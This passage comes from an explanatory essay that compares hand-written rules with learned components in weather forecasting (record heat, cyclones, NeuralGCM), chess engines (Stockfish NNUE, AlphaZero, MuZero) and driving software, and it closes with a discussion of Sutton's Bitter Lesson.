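The correction, a small fitted formula, removed most of the complete misses, which means that many of them came from a systematic bias. But it overcorrected, and only about 72 records occurred for every 100 that the corrected ensemble predicted.

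The ranking depends partly on which temperatures are treated as true. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's newer estimates contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The table uses the newer estimates. When scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost most of their advantage and sometimes did worse than ECMWF's ensemble. When scored against 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 was ahead again, and its Brier scores for records were 10% better at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours.

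This is good evidence that learned models can now forecast record heat better than a leading physics-based ensemble, although it covers only one year and one variable. Wessel and colleagues claim only that any weakness in extrapolation no longer makes the learned models' forecasts of record heat worse than ECMWF's. Messori and colleagues, whose review excluded preprints, still consider physics-based models better at forecasting records. They add that almost all published tests on records used models that issue a single forecast.

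### Training without the strongest storms

Sun and colleagues tested extrapolation more directly by training FourCastNet, a learned model, without the strongest tropical cyclones, roughly Categories 3 to 5. They then tested it on 20 storms of about Category 5. A control version lost the same amount of training data, 25%, but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times and ran each trained network from 51 slightly different starting states for each storm, which gave 5,100 forecasts per version.

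The control version forecast the storms about as well as the one trained on all the data, but the version trained without strong storms did worse. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the first two versions fell below a central pressure of 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The version trained without strong storms first predicted that Lee would weaken, and its forecasts stayed above 980 hectopascals. Such a forecast could lead people to prepare for a moderate hurricane instead of a devastating one. A forecaster could not have detected this problem from the usual scores, because all three versions predicted ordinary weather and the paths of cyclones equally well.

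Learned weather models can sometimes forecast events that are new to a region if similar events occurred elsewhere in the training data. When the researchers removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, the network could still use what it had learned from other oceans. It forecast 3 of 13 strong storms there as well as the version trained on everything, and did much better on the rest than the version trained without any strong storms. Messori and colleagues report a similar case in Dubai, where GraphCast and another learned model forecast the extreme rainfall of 2024 up to eight days ahead. The rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in the training data, but similar events had occurred elsewhere. Training on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones, probably because different processes drive the two kinds of storm.

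This is the best-controlled weather experiment here, since only the training data differed. It shows a limit of one learned model, but it does not show that adding equations helps. Within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre, even the version trained on all the data broke the wind-pressure relation given above, although it forecast the storms' strength well. Sun and colleagues therefore doubt that enforcing this relation would be enough to produce the missing storms.

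Later models have become better at forecasting cyclones without any added equations. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles on 41 storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, located about 90% of the storms more accurately than ECMWF's ensemble, but it still underestimated the strongest winds. Part of the problem may be the ERA5 training data, which also underestimates them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. The model has run live since June 2025 and forecasts storm strength better than HAFS, a specialized regional model. Its forecasts of storm paths are as accurate as those the best global models make more than a day later. For comparison, physics-based forecasting has gained about a day of useful lead time per decade.

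### Keeping the equations and learning the rest

NeuralGCM, introduced in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), combines the two approaches. It keeps a hand-written dynamical core, which solves the equations of motion, but replaces the parameterizations with a neural network. The core is differentiable, so error signals can pass back through it to the network during training, as they do through the program in DeepProbLog.

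A warmer climate is a natural test of such a hybrid. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) ran NeuralGCM for 36 simulated years with the sea surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer everywhere. They compared it with physics-based climate models run with 4 degrees of warming. The table shows changes per degree of sea-surface warming.

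| Change per degree | Physics-based models | NeuralGCM, +2 degrees | NeuralGCM, +4 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | 1.05 degrees | 0.97 degrees | 0.75 degrees |
| Precipitation | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |

NeuralGCM stayed close to the other models on these global averages, though its warming response weakened at 4 degrees. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to missing feedbacks from land. NeuralGCM's response was less plausible higher in the atmosphere. Its lower stratosphere cooled too much in the tropics, and its southern jet stream moved 0.64 degrees of latitude towards the equator per degree of warming, while in the physics-based models it moved 0.38 degrees towards the pole.

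The stratospheric error probably came from the learned component. In recent decades the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, mainly because of changes in carbon dioxide and ozone. NeuralGCM received neither as an input, so the network may have learned from correlations in the training data that a warm sea goes with a cold stratosphere, although warming the sea alone should not cool the stratosphere. Correct equations of motion didn't prevent the error, because the forecast also depended on the learned component.

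Two limits weaken these results as evidence for keeping the equations. The benchmark was a group of other models, because nobody has observed such a climate, and Chen and colleagues did not test a version without the core. There is also little sign so far of an advantage on record-breaking temperatures. Wessel and colleagues found that NeuralGCM beat ECMWF's ensemble at most heat thresholds for air about 1.5 kilometres up, but not by a statistically significant margin on records.

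Other hybrids have a longer record. In most of those reviewed by Messori and colleagues, a learned part corrects the output of a physics-based model. One such correction reduced errors in wind gust forecasts by 47%. The learned part can also come first. Using a learned global model to set the conditions at the edges of a regional physics-based model extended useful forecasts of extreme rainfall in the 2023 floods in northern China from 3 days ahead to 8.5. Gains like these were consistent across the review, but most studies compared the hybrid only with the physics-based model, so they are better evidence for adding a learned part than for keeping the physics-based one.

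Replacing a single parameterization with a learned one can also disrupt the parts around it. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that a learned replacement improved the climate model ICON-A only if researchers readjusted the remaining hand-written formulas at the same time. The same mismatch can arise in the opposite case, when someone replaces a learned circuit in a trained network with a hand-specified mechanism.

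### Stockfish

Changes are easier to measure in chess, because programmers can have two versions of a program play thousands of games against each other. Stockfish, a leading free chess program, has two main parts. A search examines possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation assigns a value to each position where the search stops.

The search is a hand-written procedure called alpha-beta. Suppose move A leaves the opponent two replies, after which the position is worth 3 or 5 to us. The opponent will choose 3, so A is worth 3. If the first reply to move B leads to a position worth 2, B can't be worth more than 2, and the search can skip the other replies to B. In this basic form, skipping them never changes the chosen move. The search finds the best move according to the position values it receives, so it can choose a bad move when those values are wrong.

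Until 2020, those values came from a hand-written formula that combined concepts chosen by chess experts. In August of that year, the developers added a small neural network, NNUE, as an alternative. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the formula and the network supply values to the same search, and that the network was trained on evaluations of millions of positions searched to moderate depth. The hand-written search therefore helped produce the network's training data.

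Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with an advantage of D points should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* puts the network's early gain at about 100 Elo, or an expected score of 64%. For a time a hybrid did even better. It used the network when the two sides had roughly equal material and the faster written formula otherwise, which added another 20 Elo.

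The written formula later lost this role. According to the Stockfish wiki, as quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network. At that difference, the stronger side should score 81% of the points. The developers deleted the formula in mid-2023. In a note reprinted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), they wrote that it made up roughly 25% of the code and no longer mattered for playing strength. They had kept it partly because they hoped it would provide useful inputs for the network or the search, but it never did.

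Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024 without the formula, gained up to 27 Elo over the previous release. It also had an updated network and a second, smaller one for positions that are easy to judge, so the gain doesn't show that deleting the formula helped.

When Stockfish removed its classical evaluation, players lost a formula they could read and controls that its replacement doesn't offer. In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a developer of a related program objects that the old evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched human thinking and that users could turn on or off.

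The evidence that the learned evaluation plays better is very strong, because the search stayed in place and the results came from actual games. It is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar positions, because a rating averages over the positions that arise in ordinary play. An evaluation could gain 250 Elo and still give the wrong score to some rare type of position that the formula scored correctly.

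Stockfish can also consult endgame tables, which store the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, but they add little to its rating.

### When the rules themselves are learned

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, went further than Stockfish by learning both how to evaluate positions and which moves to consider, entirely from games against itself. Programmers still supplied the rules as exact code, which calculated the position after each move during the search and determined whether the game was over. The same design learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, with a separate network for each.

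MuZero, which followed in 2019, learned a model to use in place of the rules. One network turns the current position into a vector, and another predicts how that vector changes after a move and what reward follows. The search runs on these predicted vectors. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned to play 57 Atari games from screen images, for which AlphaZero would have needed a written simulator.

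Replacing the rules with a learned model therefore let the system handle a much wider range of tasks without getting weaker at the old ones. This comparison is better controlled than most because the two systems used similar search and training. MuZero lost the guarantee that each move in its search is legal and leads to the right position. It performed well without that guarantee because it trained on enormous numbers of positions from the same games.

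A change of rules would probably show the difference, which tests of playing strength under fixed rules don't measure. If pawns could suddenly move two squares at any time, a programmer could edit AlphaZero's rules in minutes, and its search would immediately handle the new moves correctly, though its evaluation would still be based on the old rules. MuZero would have to learn the new rule from further play.

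### Driving

Driving software has to detect what is on the road and decide what to do. Neural networks took over detection years ago, but hand-written code long made many of the decisions, for instance by comparing possible paths and choosing one. In 2024, Tesla replaced most of the hand-written code that drove its cars on city streets with a network trained on videos of human driving. The argument for this change is that nobody can list every situation that might arise at a busy junction. The drawback is that engineers can no longer identify the line of code that makes the car stop for a red light.

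Other designs put a shield, or written check, around a learned planner. A simple one enforces a safe distance from the car in front. If both cars travel at speed v, the car behind takes t seconds to react and can brake at a rate b, and the car in front can brake at a rate c, the gap must be at least

v × t + v²/(2b) − v²/(2c).

At 30 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds, b = 6 and c = 8 metres per second squared, this gives 15 + 75 − 56.25, or about 34 metres. The formula works at any speed, including speeds that the planner's training data did not cover. But if a wet road cuts both braking rates to a third, the required gap is about 71 metres, and a check that still uses the dry values would accept a gap less than half that long. Like any shield, the check depends on the vision system.

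Crash statistics can't isolate the effect of replacing hand-written code with a neural network. A new software version usually comes with more training data, and often with new sensors or computers. Supervising drivers prevent some crashes that the software would have caused, and they may pay more or less attention as the software changes. Fleets with different designs drive in different cities, speeds and weather, and companies don't all count crashes or interventions the same way.

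To isolate the effect of replacing a learned planner with a hand-written one, a company would have to run both in the same kind of car, with the same vision system, on similar roads. Since serious crashes are rare, this would take a great deal of driving. If one planner had a serious crash every two million miles and the other every four million, driving four million miles with each would produce about two crashes and one crash, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Simulations avoid this problem, but only for situations that someone has thought of or recorded. Driving therefore provides the weakest evidence of the three fields about whether hand-written rules make a system more reliable.

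### The Bitter Lesson

Chess is also a main example in an influential argument against written knowledge. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods which make use of growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) quotes the observations on which this rests:

- Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
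- This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
- In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back.
- The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Researchers build very different kinds of knowledge into their systems. Stockfish's old formula contained expert opinions about what makes a position good. The rules of chess define the game, so a program that follows them makes no approximation. An argument against building in expert opinions therefore doesn't automatically apply to building in rules.

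Built-in knowledge often helps at first, but not always. The hybrid version of Stockfish was stronger than the network alone. However, the neural module networks connected in a chain did much worse on new combinations of characters than general-purpose networks with no such structure.

Sutton's claim that built-in human knowledge eventually holds back progress fits Stockfish well. He argues that time spent adding knowledge is time not spent on methods that use more computation, and that the knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra computation harder to exploit. Stockfish's developers saw little reason to keep maintaining a formula that took up a quarter of their code and no longer improved play. The claim fits weather forecasting less well. Physics-based models improved steadily for decades, and they made learned forecasting possible by producing the data and starting states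 it needs, although learned models then overtook them on average scores.

Search is a procedure that people write, and Sutton counts it among the general methods, so his essay does not oppose hand-written code as such. TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) also objects to one of his examples, Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sutton credits massive search, but Deep Blue also had opening moves from grandmasters and a search designed specifically for games. This correction to the history is fair, but it doesn't weaken Sutton's argument much, because AlphaZero later learned to play without openings or advice from experts.

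Another reply, which TechTalks cites from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, is that learning everything would require many orders of magnitude more computation. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* estimates that repeating what evolution has learned could take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, compared with about 10²⁶ for current AI models. That is a strong reason to reuse existing knowledge, but not necessarily to write it as rules, since language models get human knowledge from text and learned weather models get some physics from ERA5.

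Some of these systems kept hand-specified components, while others replaced even exact ones with learned ones. Stockfish dropped its hand-written position evaluation but kept its search and the rules of chess. MuZero plans without being given the rules and lost no strength, and GraphCast forecasts without the equations of motion and gained accuracy on average.

The reasons for these two replacements were different. A computer can solve the equations of motion only approximately, using a lot of computation and rough formulas for anything smaller than a grid cell, so a learned model could be both faster and more accurate. The rules of chess are exact and take almost no computation to apply. Replacing them with a learned model could not improve chess play much, but it let the same system learn games for which nobody had supplied a simulator.

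Like the rules of chess, the carry algorithm is short and exact, and it takes little compute to run. A learned adder can at best match its accuracy, however much computing power is available, so Sutton's argument gives little reason to remove a working adder. The argument applies more strongly to the parts around the adder, such as hand-written conditions for recognizing arithmetic in ordinary sentences.
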